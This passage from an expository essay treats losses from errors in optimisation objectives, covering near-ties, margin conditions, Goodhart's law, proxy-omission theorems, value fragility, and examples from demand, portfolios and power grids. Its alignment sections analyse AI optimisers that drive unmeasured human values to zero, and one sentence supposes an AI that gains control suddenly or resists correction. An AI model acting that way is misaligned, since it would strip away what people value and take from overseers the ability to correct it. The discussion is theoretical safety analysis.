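The quadratic law also covers indivisible choices, because a linear objective has the same best value on a list of separate options as on their convex hull. If the driver in the earlier parcel example misjudged the parcels' values rather than their weights, his loss on any one day would still jump, but his average loss over many varied days would be quadratic in the error. The law does not apply to errors about the weights, because those errors change which loads look feasible.

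### Near-ties

The more projects there are, the closer the best two tend to be in value. Suppose the values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With two projects, the better one leads by less than 0.01 in 2% of problems. With a hundred, the best leads by less than 0.01 in 63% of them. If the planner overvalues the runner-up by 0.01, her average loss is 0.0001 with two projects and 0.0027 with a hundred. Reducing the error to 0.001 cuts the second figure to 0.000047, a 57-fold fall, whereas the quadratic law predicts a hundredfold one. The law holds for small enough errors in both cases, but with a hundred projects they must be well below 0.01, the typical lead.

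If the density of gaps has no limit near zero, the average loss is no longer quadratic even for tiny errors. Suppose a share tᵏ of problems have a gap below t, for t between 0 and 1. The average loss from overvaluing the second project by e is then

∫₀ᵉ g · k gᵏ⁻¹ dg = [k/(k + 1)] eᵏ⁺¹.

| k | Share of problems with a gap below 0.01 | Average loss, e = 0.1 | Average loss, e = 0.01 | Fall in the average loss |
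|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 0.0072 | 0.00057 | 13-fold |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.0105 | 0.00033 | 32-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 100-fold |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.00067 | 0.0000007 | 1,000-fold |

When k is 0.1, the average loss is almost proportional to the error. It is still far smaller than the error, because most of the gaps are tiny and choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal projects causes very little loss, or none if they are exactly tied.

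In statistics, a margin condition limits the share of problems that are near-ties. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, use one for polytopes. It requires that, excluding exact ties, the share of problems in which the best vertex beats the next-best value by less than t is at most a constant times t^k. They note that a collection of problems generally meets the condition for some positive k. It holds with k = 1 if the true costs are a linear function of the data and the data have a bounded density. If no problem has a gap below some fixed amount, it holds for every positive k.

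Hu and colleagues show that, without a margin condition, average regret is at most proportional to the average prediction error. With a margin condition, the bound tightens to order eᵏ⁺¹, provided that predictions are rarely wrong by much more than e. If the prediction error shrinks like 1/√n with n observations, the bound on average regret shrinks like 1/n when k = 1, compared with 1/√n without the margin condition.

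This result changes which learning method looks best. One method fits a model to the costs and then optimises. Another picks the model whose decisions would have cost least on past data. In a simulated problem with one variable, Hu and colleagues found that regret fell roughly as 1/n with the first method and as n^(−2/3) with the second, although the second seems better suited to the task. The second method compares models only by their decisions, so it cannot distinguish between two switching points that lie between the same two observations.

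The first method loses this advantage if the model has the wrong form, because its error then stays large however much data it has. Hu and colleagues ran a route-finding experiment on a grid with 40 roads. A linear model that was too simple for the true costs did better when they trained it to make good decisions than when they fitted it to the costs. A flexible model fitted to the costs did better than both linear versions, and nearly as well as a model of the correct form.

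Margin conditions come from classification theory, where the choice is between labels. Researchers had conjectured that 1/n was the fastest possible rate there, and that methods that first estimate probabilities were generally slower than those that minimise classification errors directly. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) disproved both conjectures. In Hu and colleagues' formula, rates faster than 1/n correspond to k above 1. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to algorithms that learn while they act and can choose only from a limited set of policies.

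### When the average is the wrong measure

A planner who makes a single decision faces a single gap, and she loses either none of it or all of it. If the gap is 0.05 and she overvalues the second project by 0.06, she loses 0.05 every year she chooses between the same two projects. The average loss becomes quadratic in the error only across problems whose gaps differ.

In *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) compare the likely error with the predicted gap for a single decision. They score each past prediction and use the scores to find a threshold η that a new score will stay below with a probability of, say, 90%. With two options, the score of a wrong choice is its loss plus twice the predicted gap Γ. The loss therefore exceeds η − 2Γ with probability at most 10%, and if η ≤ 2Γ, the choice is right with probability at least 90%. The same bound holds for any polytope if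 Γ is the predicted gap to the next-best vertex. In tests on small knapsack problems, they certified zero loss at the 90% level for 31% of decisions. The 90% is an average over new cases that resemble the past ones, so it may be too high or too low for a particular kind of case.

A planner who fears the worst case might also split her budget, even though a linear objective never requires it. Suppose the first project appears better by 0.02, but this estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. If she spends everything on the first project, she could lose up to 0.08. If she spends 40% on the second, she can lose at most 0.048, whichever project is better. But if all gaps in the range are equally likely, splitting raises her average loss from 0.016 to 0.024.

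Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in larger knapsack problems. Minimising the worst-case regret, without having to choose a vertex, reduced the average regret in the worst 5% of cases from 60.6 to 52.6 but raised the overall average from 7.6 to 11.1.

The average loss can also be linear in the error if the gaps cluster just below the size of the error. A smooth density rules this out for small errors, but someone who profits from the error can cause it. Suppose a supplier knows that a buyer overvalues its product by e. The supplier can raise its price until its offer is almost e worse than a rival's, and the buyer will still accept, losing nearly e on every purchase. If she halves her error, the supplier has to halve its markup, so her loss falls only by half.

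### A robot with two possible rewards

The choice between two projects also appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers in this field often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like an example of this law is in fact the best available.

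In the post's main example, a robot can move along a row of three squares. One possible reward function gives it 1 for each turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second, and has no way to learn more. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so the robot goes left and stays there. The possible shares of time in each square form a polytope, as in standard models of sequential decisions, and the robot's policy is at a vertex.

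This small difference in probability makes the second reward irrelevant. That seems wrong, but a robot that kept walking back and forth would spend half its time in the middle square and earn only 0.25 per turn under either reward. Armstrong points out that even someone who wanted the right-hand reward would prefer a robot that committed to the more likely one, if they didn't yet know which reward they would want.

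An error in the probabilities matters only if it reverses their order. If the correct probability of the left-hand reward is 70% and the robot uses 51%, it still goes left and the error causes no loss. If it uses 49%, it goes right and the expected loss is 0.4 per turn. If the correct figure is 50.1% and the robot uses 49.9%, it goes the wrong way, but the expected loss is only 0.002. The robot may earn nothing even with the correct probabilities, because the less likely reward may be the true one. That loss comes from missing information, like the loss of the buyer who had to decide before she knew the cost.

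Diminishing returns remove the jump. In Armstrong's version, after n turns in a square the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1, and the robot gives less weight to later turns. As long as both rewards have nonzero probability, the best policy keeps returning to both squares.

If we ignore walking time, the betting rule from the previous section shows how the division of time depends on the curvature s. If p is the probability of the left-hand reward, the ratio of time on the left to time on the right is [p/(1 − p)]^(1/s). When s is 0.1, so that the rewards are nearly linear, the robot spends 51% of its time on the left if p is 50.1% and 98% if p is 60%. With logarithmic rewards (s = 1), the robot's time on the left is 50.1% and 60% for the same two values of p.

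Diminishing returns reduce the loss from errors near a tie and increase the loss from other errors. With logarithmic rewards, using 49.9% when the correct figure is 50.1% causes a loss of 0.000008, compared with 0.002 in the linear case. But using 60% when the correct figure is 70% causes a loss of 0.022, compared with zero in the linear case.

Compromises between the rewards can also make the jumps smaller. Armstrong adds two squares: one gives 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and the other gives the reverse. At 50.1%, the robot goes to the first compromise square and expects 0.6 per turn. If an error reverses the order of the probabilities, it goes to the second and loses 0.0004 per turn instead of 0.002. It goes all the way to the left only if p exceeds 62.5%. The extra vertices create more switching points, but a mistaken switch loses less reward. With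 many more compromises, the boundary would approach a smooth curve, like the limit of the boat's range.

The jumps are larger when the rewards conflict more strongly. In another of Armstrong's examples, each option gives 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, and the same reversal loses 0.0032 per turn. Armstrong describes the difference in terms of the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where neither reward can rise without lowering the other. Small errors have small effects if this boundary is rounded, but are likely to push the outcome to one end if it is flat.

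Armstrong concludes that we need not worry too much about Goodhart's law under four conditions. The robot must maximise the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards, not just the most likely one. The rewards must be on comparable scales. The candidates must reflect any diminishing returns in what people value. One commenter on the post thought this would be difficult because the exact rate at which returns diminish is hard to infer. Finally, the candidates must include the true reward, and the robot must not give it too low a probability.

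Armstrong considers the last condition the hardest to meet. Proxies tend to be too simple, and a learning process that favours simple rewards will assign too little probability to complex ones. If the true reward is not among the candidates, the robot's error may be large even when it weighs the candidates it has perfectly.

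## Proxies that leave something out

A robot's candidate rewards may all leave out something people care about, so that none of them is the true reward. This omission can push the robot's choice to a boundary far from the true optimum. Welfare is usually steep there, as it is at a true boundary optimum, but only because the choice is already bad.

### What happens to an ignored attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by a list of attributes. Welfare and a cost function both rise with each attribute, and the cost must stay below a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step, always within the limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

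If the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lower bound. Suppose an ignored attribute were still above its bound. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The robot could then raise the proxy by using those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state could not have been final.

This proof does not use true welfare, so the theorem alone cannot show that the outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal".

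A system that recommends content illustrates the model. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each and a welfare of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero, so welfare is 14.1. If the proxy ignored only one attribute, welfare would be 17.3.

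### A wrong weight and a missing one

Neth uses an example with two attributes, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). Welfare is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both 3.32 and welfare is 6.64. The cost limit binds, but both attributes are well above their lower bounds. An optimiser that maximises x alone sets y to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19 and x = 4.25. Welfare is then 4.25, a loss of 2.40.

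If the optimiser instead gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of w, it chooses 2^y = w·2^x as long as w is at least 1/19. The loss is then log₂[(1 + w)²/(4w)].

| Weight on y | x | y | Welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 3.39 | 3.25 | 6.64 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

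A weight of 0.91 on y is equivalent to overweighting x by 10%. This error, like the household's wrong weight, only moves the choice along the limit, so it causes almost no loss. Leaving y out is also an error in its weight, but it sets the weight to zero, which is an error of 100%.

At the proxy's corner, where x is 4.25 and y is zero, a small increase in y requires giving up only 1/19 as much x, so welfare rises by about 0.95 per unit of y. Requiring the optimiser to keep y at 0.1 or more would raise welfare by 0.095. At the true optimum, raising y by the same 0.1 along the limit would lower welfare by 0.007. Small corrections are valuable at the proxy's corner because the existing error is large.

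Small corrections to the proxy, however, may achieve nothing. Raising the weight on y from zero to 0.05 leaves the choice at the same wrong corner. Small errors likewise leave the choice unchanged when the true optimum is at a corner.

The loss from omitting a variable grows with resources, but the loss from a wrong weight does not. With a cost limit of 2,000 instead of 20, the best attainable welfare is 19.93. Overweighting x by 10% still loses 0.003, while ignoring y loses 8.97, leaving welfare at 10.97.

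The theorem assumes that increasing any attribute always uses more resources, which rules out attributes that help to produce one another. A factory that maximises output and places no value on its workers' health will still keep them well enough to work. Suppose beauty makes happiness easier to produce, so that the limit becomes 2^(x − y/4) + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimiser that maximises x alone now chooses y = 2 and x = 4.5, so y stays well above zero. Welfare is 6.5, which is 0.99 below the best attainable value of 7.49. How far an ignored attribute falls therefore depends on how much it contributes to what the proxy measures.

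### When an omission makes things worse

An omission causes no loss if the ignored attribute should be at its lower bound. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and welfare is x + 2y. At the best state with x = 0, a small increase in x requires reducing y by two thirds as much, but each unit of y adds twice as much welfare. The best value of x is therefore zero, and a proxy that ignores x leads to the best state.

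Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of welfare, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit (ignoring the lower bounds) and reach at least that level must be closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must either break the cost limit or push welfare below the chosen level.

Compactness holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy would push welfare below any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. In the example with happiness and beauty, if y could fall to −100, maximising x would push y that low. This would raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, but welfare would fall to −95.7.

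One of Neth's two objections is that the theorem concerns what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and they may not be. With a lower bound of zero, for example, an optimiser that starts at x = y = 2 raises welfare from 4 to 4.25, even though it maximises the wrong objective and Compactness holds.

Compactness also excludes any welfare function that is bounded below. If the chosen welfare level is below the bound, every state reaches it, leaving only the cost limit, which lets attributes fall indefinitely. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states in the same order as x + y, so the true optimum and the proxy's choice don't change, but Compactness fails.

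Neth suggests two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, is that every state that maximises true welfare has at least one ignored attribute above its lower bound. If it holds, optimising the proxy must miss the true optimum, because it drives all the ignored attributes to their lower bounds. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a fair settlement would leave something for at least one person absent from the talks.

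Actual Balance requires that some ignored attribute is now above its lower bound, and that its fall to that bound would make things worse than they are now, whatever happened to the other attributes. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy leads to a worse state than the starting point. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for minimal significance.

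In the example with happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds if the optimiser starts at x = y = 3, where welfare is 6, because no feasible state without beauty has welfare above 4.25. It fails at x = y = 2. With a cost limit of 2,000, it also fails at x = y = 3, because happiness alone can then bring welfare to 10.97. Optimising the proxy then improves on the starting point, but the loss relative to the best attainable state is larger than under the original cost limit.

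Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since the theorem already puts every ignored attribute at its lower bound. It is useful because it replaces an abstract condition with a question people can answer for particular attributes. Neth thinks the answer will often be yes, because the present world is at least somewhat balanced.

Both conditions depend only on how welfare ranks the states, so they can show that a loss exists but not how large it is. The omission that loses 2.40 in the original example loses only 0.013 on Neth's scale from 0 to 1. To measure the loss, Neth defines an "ideal proxy loss", the shortfall from the true optimum, and an "actual proxy loss", the shortfall from the present state. For an optimiser that starts at x = y = 3, these are 2.40 and 1.75. If it starts at x = y = 2, the ideal loss is still 2.40 but the actual loss is −0.25. Finding and maximising the true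 welfare function is worthwhile if doing so uses up less welfare than the ideal proxy loss.

### Stopping early and changing the proxy

All these results describe where the optimiser ends up, but welfare may rise for some time before it falls. Suppose the optimiser starts at x = y = 2 and uses up the spare resources before it touches y. It can raise x to 4 while y stays at 2, which raises welfare from 4 to 6. After that, it can raise x only by reducing y. Raising x from 4 to 4.25 reduces y from 2 to 0, and welfare falls to 4.25.

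Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that has to keep the ignored attributes at their initial levels, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in welfare. Starting at x = y = 3, the robot would raise x to 3.58, where welfare would be 0.06 below the maximum. Starting at x = y = 2, it would raise x to 6, where welfare would be 0.64 below the maximum. This approach is difficult because the robot must hold constant a long list of things that nobody has specified.

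The paper also considers changing the proxy as the world changes. An attribute's sensitivity is the welfare gained per unit of cost spent on it. At the true optimum in the example, x and y have the same sensitivity, which equals the multiplier on the cost limit. At the proxy's corner, the sensitivity of y is 19 times that of x. Assuming compactness, concave welfare and convex costs, the state converges to the best one if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot keeps all the others constant.

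Neth objects that this procedure requires someone to measure every attribute and how strongly it affects true welfare, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a less ambitious approach, which is to stop as soon as things get worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether welfare is rising or falling, but changes in welfare may appear late or have some other cause. The example leaves little room for delay, because welfare starts to fall as soon as the spare resources run out.

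### Small mistakes from a bad starting point

Welfare can also be steep at the chosen point when no constraint binds. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen studied "near-rational" behaviour, in which people or firms fail to maximise their own payoff but lose very little. In their model of the business cycle, some firms keep prices and wages fixed when the money supply changes. Each loses only a second-order amount, but the effect on total output and employment is first-order.

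A monopoly shows that such a mistake can also have a first-order effect on welfare. Suppose a firm has no production costs and can sell q units at a price of 1 − q. Its profit, q(1 − q), is highest at q = 0.5, an interior optimum. The total benefit to the firm and its customers is q − q²/2, which is still rising at a rate of 0.5 per unit at that point. If the firm produces 0.45 by mistake, its profit falls by 0.0025, but the total benefit falls by 0.026. If the mistake is only 0.005, profit falls by 0.000025 and the total benefit by 0.0025, so the ratio of the two losses rises from about ten to about a hundred.

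Producing 0.55 would also reduce the firm's profit by 0.0025, but it would raise the total benefit by 0.024. At the socially best output of 1, the total benefit is flat to first order, so producing 0.95 instead would lower it by only 0.00125.

The monopoly maximises profit, a proxy that ignores its customers' gains. It therefore resembles the farmer who always understated the value of her crop by 0.2. Her additional errors had first-order effects, which mostly averaged out if the errors were equally likely in either direction. The effects do not average out in Akerlof and Yellen's model, because all the firms that keep their old prices face the same change in the money supply.

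### How fragile is value?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have long debated a claim called value fragility. In one common version, a future optimised intensely for one value system will have little value according to another that differs even slightly. If the claim is true, a very powerful AI with nearly correct values could produce a nearly worthless future.

This claim rests partly on the same argument about resources that proves the omission theorem. A future that people would consider good uses energy and materials, and most other goals would be better served by using them differently. Optimisation will therefore tend to remove what people value unless something in the AI's goals protects it.

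In the traditional examples, a designer writes down human values and forgets one. Leaving out consciousness produces a universe in which nobody experiences anything, and leaving out variety produces the same pleasant moment repeated forever. The quadratic bound requires the slope of the error to be small, but when a proxy omits an attribute, the slope of the error in that direction is the attribute's entire marginal value, even if the omission is only one missing line in a long description.

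The illustrations also assume that the missing item is necessary for anything else to matter. If welfare in the example were the product of x and y instead of their sum, ignoring y would reduce welfare from 11.04 to zero. Even then, maximising x^1.1·y, which overweights x by 10% in the exponent, would lose only about 0.008. So an omission can eliminate all welfare even when a small error in weighting does almost no harm.

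*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives a more extreme case. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values is essentially a one-bit change, but it leads an optimiser to the worst possible outcome. The piece adds that small changes usually have small effects. These claims are consistent because the number of symbols changed is a poor measure of how much two objectives disagree. If the optimiser in the example minimised x + y, it would choose zero of both, and its objective would have the wrong slope in every direction.

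Sceptics of value fragility doubt that an AI would acquire its values from a list. A person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on many pictures of faces is more likely to get the shape of the nostrils slightly wrong. Values learned from many examples of human flourishing might likewise be slightly off without missing anything essential. If the error were small in value or slope at every feasible choice, the theorems would support the sceptics. In the example, a wrong weight of this kind caused a loss of only 0.003, even with a hundred times the resources.

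Other researchers accept that the loss is at most 2e when a proxy is within e of true welfare everywhere, but argue that real proxies fail to generalise because they are accurate only in familiar conditions. A standard example is the story of a colonial government that offered a bounty for dead snakes, which led people to breed snakes. The number of dead snakes may have been a good measure of success before people started breeding them, but it was useless afterwards.

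The same thing can happen with happiness and beauty if the two have been equal in every state that people have observed. The proxy 2x then matches true welfare exactly in all the data, but an optimiser that maximises it still drives y to zero, where the proxy is 8.50 and welfare is 4.25. The proxy's error is zero on past data but 4.25 at the state the optimiser chooses, and neither the quadratic bound nor the 2e bound protects against this.

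This reply identifies the right condition but does not show that learned values fail it. The proxy also does not have to be accurate everywhere. The proof of the 2e bound requires only that the proxy not underrate the true optimum by more than e or overrate the chosen state by more than e. A proxy that scored terrible states far too low would be very inaccurate, but it would never lead an optimiser to choose them.

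The dangerous errors are overestimates in unfamiliar states, and a strong optimiser selects for them. In image recognition, when researchers searched without restriction for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, they often got patterns of noise. Some people attribute such failures to overly narrow training data and expect richer data to correct them. Others doubt that anyone could verify that it had done so for human values, because people cannot state exactly what the system should have learned.

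*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some gap between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable for general-purpose AI. Errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation prevent a trained model from fully satisfying its specified objective, and that objective itself differs from what people intended. The paper concludes that such systems are candidates for a strong form of Goodhart's law. But the order of the loss depends on the kind of gap, which could be a slightly wrong weight, a missing attribute or an overestimate in some unfamiliar state.

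The sceptics also question whether an AI's first set of values would be final. If AI systems gain influence gradually and people can still modify them, the outcome depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems' influence grows. This is close to Neth's advice to stop when things get worse. This approach would not help if an AI gained control suddenly or resisted correction, and the theorems about small errors give no information about how likely that is.

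Another possible safeguard is an AI that gives at least some weight to what other people value. In the example, a weight of 0.01 on y has no effect when the cost limit is 20. When the limit is 2,000, the same weight raises y to 4.31, more than under the best plan at the old limit. Welfare rises to 15.26, above its old maximum of 6.64 but still 4.67 below the new maximum.

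## How often optima lie on a boundary: households, portfolios and power grids

The practical importance of these results depends on how often optima in real problems lie on a boundary. That can mean three things, each relevant to a different kind of error.

Suppose a planner gives her whole budget to the best of a hundred projects. The budget binds, so understating it or wasting part of it causes a first-order loss. The share of cases in which at least one constraint binds therefore indicates how often constraint errors and execution errors cause first-order losses.

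Ninety-nine of the projects get nothing, and a small error about the value of any one of them usually doesn't change the allocation. The number of variables at a bound indicates how much of the objective an optimiser can get slightly wrong without reducing welfare.

If the second-best project is worth almost as much as the best, however, a small error can still move the whole budget. How often small errors in the objective change the choice depends on how often the best two options are this close in value. We can't infer that from the budget or the ninety-nine zeros, which are the same whether the best project is worth slightly more than the next or much more.

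### Goods that households don't buy

Economists usually assume that a household always wants more of something, and they often treat saving as another good. These assumptions make the budget bind for every household. Purchases of individual goods are more informative, because a household can buy some goods and not others.

Supermarket scanner data contain many zeros. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) uses sales of canned tuna at Dominick's Finer Foods, an American chain, and about 44% of observations have zero market share. *Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015) uses the same chain's cola sales in one week of March 1997, and about a quarter of observations are zero.

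These figures describe store sales rather than household purchases. If a store sells none of a product in a week, none of its customers bought any, and even if it sells a few cans, most of its customers bought none. The share of zeros among individual households must therefore be higher than 44% for tuna and a quarter for cola.

Some zeros are not corner solutions in the textbook sense, because the product may have been out of stock or the household may still have had some in the cupboard. If a household has a 10% chance of buying tuna each week, independent of other weeks, about 90% of its weekly records will be zeros, but the chance that it buys none in a year is only 0.4%.

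Zeros also become rarer as goods are grouped more coarsely, so the share of variables at a bound depends on how finely the problem is divided into variables. If a household has a 10% chance of buying each of ten brands of cola in a given month, independently of the others, 90% of its monthly records for single brands are zeros, compared with 35% for cola as a whole. Almost no household has a zero for food. The cola study defined products and markets as finely as the data allowed, and it attributes its many zeros to this choice.

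Demand is harder to estimate when some households buy none of a good. A household that buys no lamb doesn't respond to a small change in the price of lamb, and its responses to other prices depend on which goods it does buy. Fitting smooth demand equations to all households gives biased estimates, and dropping the households with zero purchases leaves an unrepresentative sample.

Wales and Woodland addressed this problem in *Estimation of consumer demand systems with binding non-negativity constraints* (1983). Each household maximises a utility function with a random component, and the Kuhn–Tucker conditions determine which goods it buys. Ransom, in *A Comment on Consumer Demand Systems with Binding Non-Negativity Constraints*, relates their model to Amemiya's 1974 version of the Tobit model, a regression for quantities that cannot fall below a limit. The link is useful because Amemiya's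 simple estimation procedure also works for some cases of Wales and Woodland's model. Bhat's later model of leisure activities and vehicles belongs to the same family.

In *Microeconometric Demand System with Binding Nonnegativity Constraints*, Lee and Pitt (1986) use virtual prices. A good's virtual price is the price at which a household would freely choose to buy exactly none of it. If the shop charges more, the household buys none.

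The gap between the market price and a household's virtual price is the multiplier on the constraint that purchases can't be negative. Suppose smoked salmon costs $6 a packet and the household's virtual price is $4. A shopping assistant's error then causes a loss only if it overrates the first packet by more than $2.

A count of zeros doesn't measure this gap. The household would also buy none if its virtual price were $5.99, but then a two-cent error would be enough to change its choice. The gap is especially hard to estimate from Dominick's data because the chain recorded a product's price as zero in any week when it sold none, so the prices that customers turned down are missing.

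Many demand models use the logarithm of a product's market share, which is undefined when the share is zero, so researchers often replace each zero with a tiny positive number. Using the smallest positive share in the tuna data, about 0.00001, gives a logarithm of −11.5, while using 10⁻²⁰ gives −46. The tuna study tested replacements across this range and concluded that the usual large-sample approximation for the demand estimates may perform poorly with any of them.

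#### Total demand is smoother than individual demand

Each household's demand has a kink at the price where the household stops buying, but total demand may not. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) splits total demand into a main linear part, which depends only on consumers' average preferences, and a correction for corner solutions. The correction depends on the whole distribution of preferences, because differences between consumers determine which constraints bind.

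Suppose each consumer buys b − p units at price p, or none if p exceeds b. If b is 0.5 for everyone, average demand has a kink at a price of 0.5, where everyone stops buying. If b is instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average is still 0.5, but average demand is (1 − p)²/2, which has no kink at prices between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.5, the identical consumers buy nothing and the varied ones buy 0.125 units on average, a difference due entirely to the variation in b.

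At this price, half of the varied consumers buy none of the good, but only 2% have a b within 0.01 of the price. If an adviser overrates the good by 0.01 for everyone, each buyer loses 0.00005 and almost all the non-buyers lose nothing, so the average loss is about half as large. Having many consumers at zero therefore reduces the loss from an error in the objective, and the few who are close to switching between buying and not buying add very little to it.

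### Portfolios without short sales

An investor who divides her wealth among many assets faces a similar problem. Selling an asset short, which means selling borrowed units of it, gives it a negative weight in her portfolio. If she can't sell short, every weight must be zero or more. In mean-variance analysis, the standard approach, she trades off the portfolio's expected return against the variance of that return.

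Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, calculated what happens when the expected return of a single asset rises. With short sales barred, a surprisingly small increase removed half the securities from the portfolio but hardly changed its expected return or standard deviation. When the budget was the only constraint, they found that the weights, expected return and variance could all be extremely sensitive to such an increase.

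An example shows how the holdings can change so much with so little loss. An investor has $100,000 to divide among ten funds. Each fund's return has a standard deviation of 20% a year, and the correlation between any two funds' returns is 0.75. Five funds have an expected return of 8.16%, and the other five have 8.00%. She maximises the expected return minus half the variance, which is approximately the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Her best portfolio has 18% in each of the funds with the higher expected return and 2% in each of the others.

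Suppose she overestimates the return on one of the better funds by 0.2 percentage points. She puts 36% in that fund and 16% in each of the other four better funds, and drops the remaining five. But the portfolio's true expected return goes only from 8.14% to 8.16%, and its standard deviation from 17.8% to 18.0%. In terms of growth, the error costs her $18 a year.

| Overestimate of one fund's return (percentage points) | Funds held, no short sales | Yearly loss, no short sales | Yearly loss, short sales allowed |
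|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| 0.2 | 5 | $18 | $18 |
| 0.6 | 5 | $146 | $162 |
| 4 | 1 | $402 | $7,200 |

The loss is quadratic for small errors even though the budget binds throughout, as with the household's misjudged weights. By contrast, leaving 1% of her money idle would cost her $50 a year.

The last row of the table is not an extreme case. If she estimates a fund's expected return from 25 years of data, the standard error is 4 percentage points, twenty times the error that emptied half her portfolio. *Computing Efficient Frontiers* points out that a longer record may include returns from a market that has since changed. With errors this large, the ban on short sales protects her by limiting a loss that would otherwise have no such limit. The worst she can do while fully invested is to put everything in one of the poorer funds, which costs her $562 a year.

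Chopra and Ziemba, cited in *Computing Efficient Frontiers*, compared errors in means, variances and covariances by their effect on the investor's utility. That is a better measure of how much an error matters than the change in holdings, which can be large even when almost no utility is lost.

When funds drop out of this portfolio, the holdings change gradually, whereas under a linear objective they can jump. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Mean-Variance Portfolio Problems*, the best holdings are a piecewise linear function of the expected returns. In the example, each 0.1 added to the overrated fund's estimated return raises its share by 9 percentage points until the five poorer funds have shrunk to zero, and by 8 points after that.

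Best and Grauer's "half the securities" comes from particular calculations, not from an average over real portfolios. The number of zero weights depends heavily on the investor. In the example, someone half as averse to risk would hold only the five better funds even with perfect estimates, while someone twice as averse would hold all ten. For the more averse investor, it would take an overestimate of 1.2 percentage points, rather than 0.2, to reduce the poorer five to zero. There seems to be no representative count of how many assets get a zero weight when investors can't sell short.

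### Transmission limits and their prices

Electricity markets provide much more direct evidence, because grid operators solve an optimisation problem every few minutes and publish the multipliers, or shadow prices. The operator looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. When the plan that would be cheapest without line limits overloads a line, the operator has to use more expensive generators elsewhere. The line's shadow price is the saving from one more megawatt (MW) of capacity on it.

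In Texas, at least one transmission constraint was binding 86% of the time in 2024, up from 78% in 2023 and 75% in 2022, according to Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report* (2025). The firm monitors the market run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. It counts a constraint as binding only if keeping the flow within the limit raises the cost of generation.

The 86% figure covers only transmission constraints. Supply must also equal demand at every moment, and many generators run at full capacity, so some constraint is binding practically all the time. In the 14% of the time when no transmission constraint was binding, a small error about a line's capacity would usually have cost nothing, but wasted electricity would still have had to be replaced.

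In a power grid, many variables can be at a bound at once. Suppose each generator offers all its output at a single price, so the operator's problem is linear. If there are no ties, the number of generators running between their minimum and maximum output is at most one more than the number of binding transmission limits, and every other generator is at its minimum or maximum. Real dispatch is more complicated because offers often rise with output and operators must also hold reserves.

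Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives congestion event hours, the total hours of congestion across all facilities, for PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The real-time total for 2025 was 30,485 hours, or about 3.5 congested facilities in an average hour. The total for the day-ahead market, where companies trade electricity for the following day, was 76,525 hours, or about 8.7 facilities in an average hour. In the simplified linear model, 3.5 binding limits would leave at most four or five generators between their own limits.

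#### From frequency to cost

These frequencies are a poor guide to the size of the losses from errors. MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that PJM's congestion costs rose by 81% to $3.17 billion in 2025, while its real-time congestion hours rose by 10% and its day-ahead hours fell slightly. One transformer accounted for $286.5 million, or 9% of the total.

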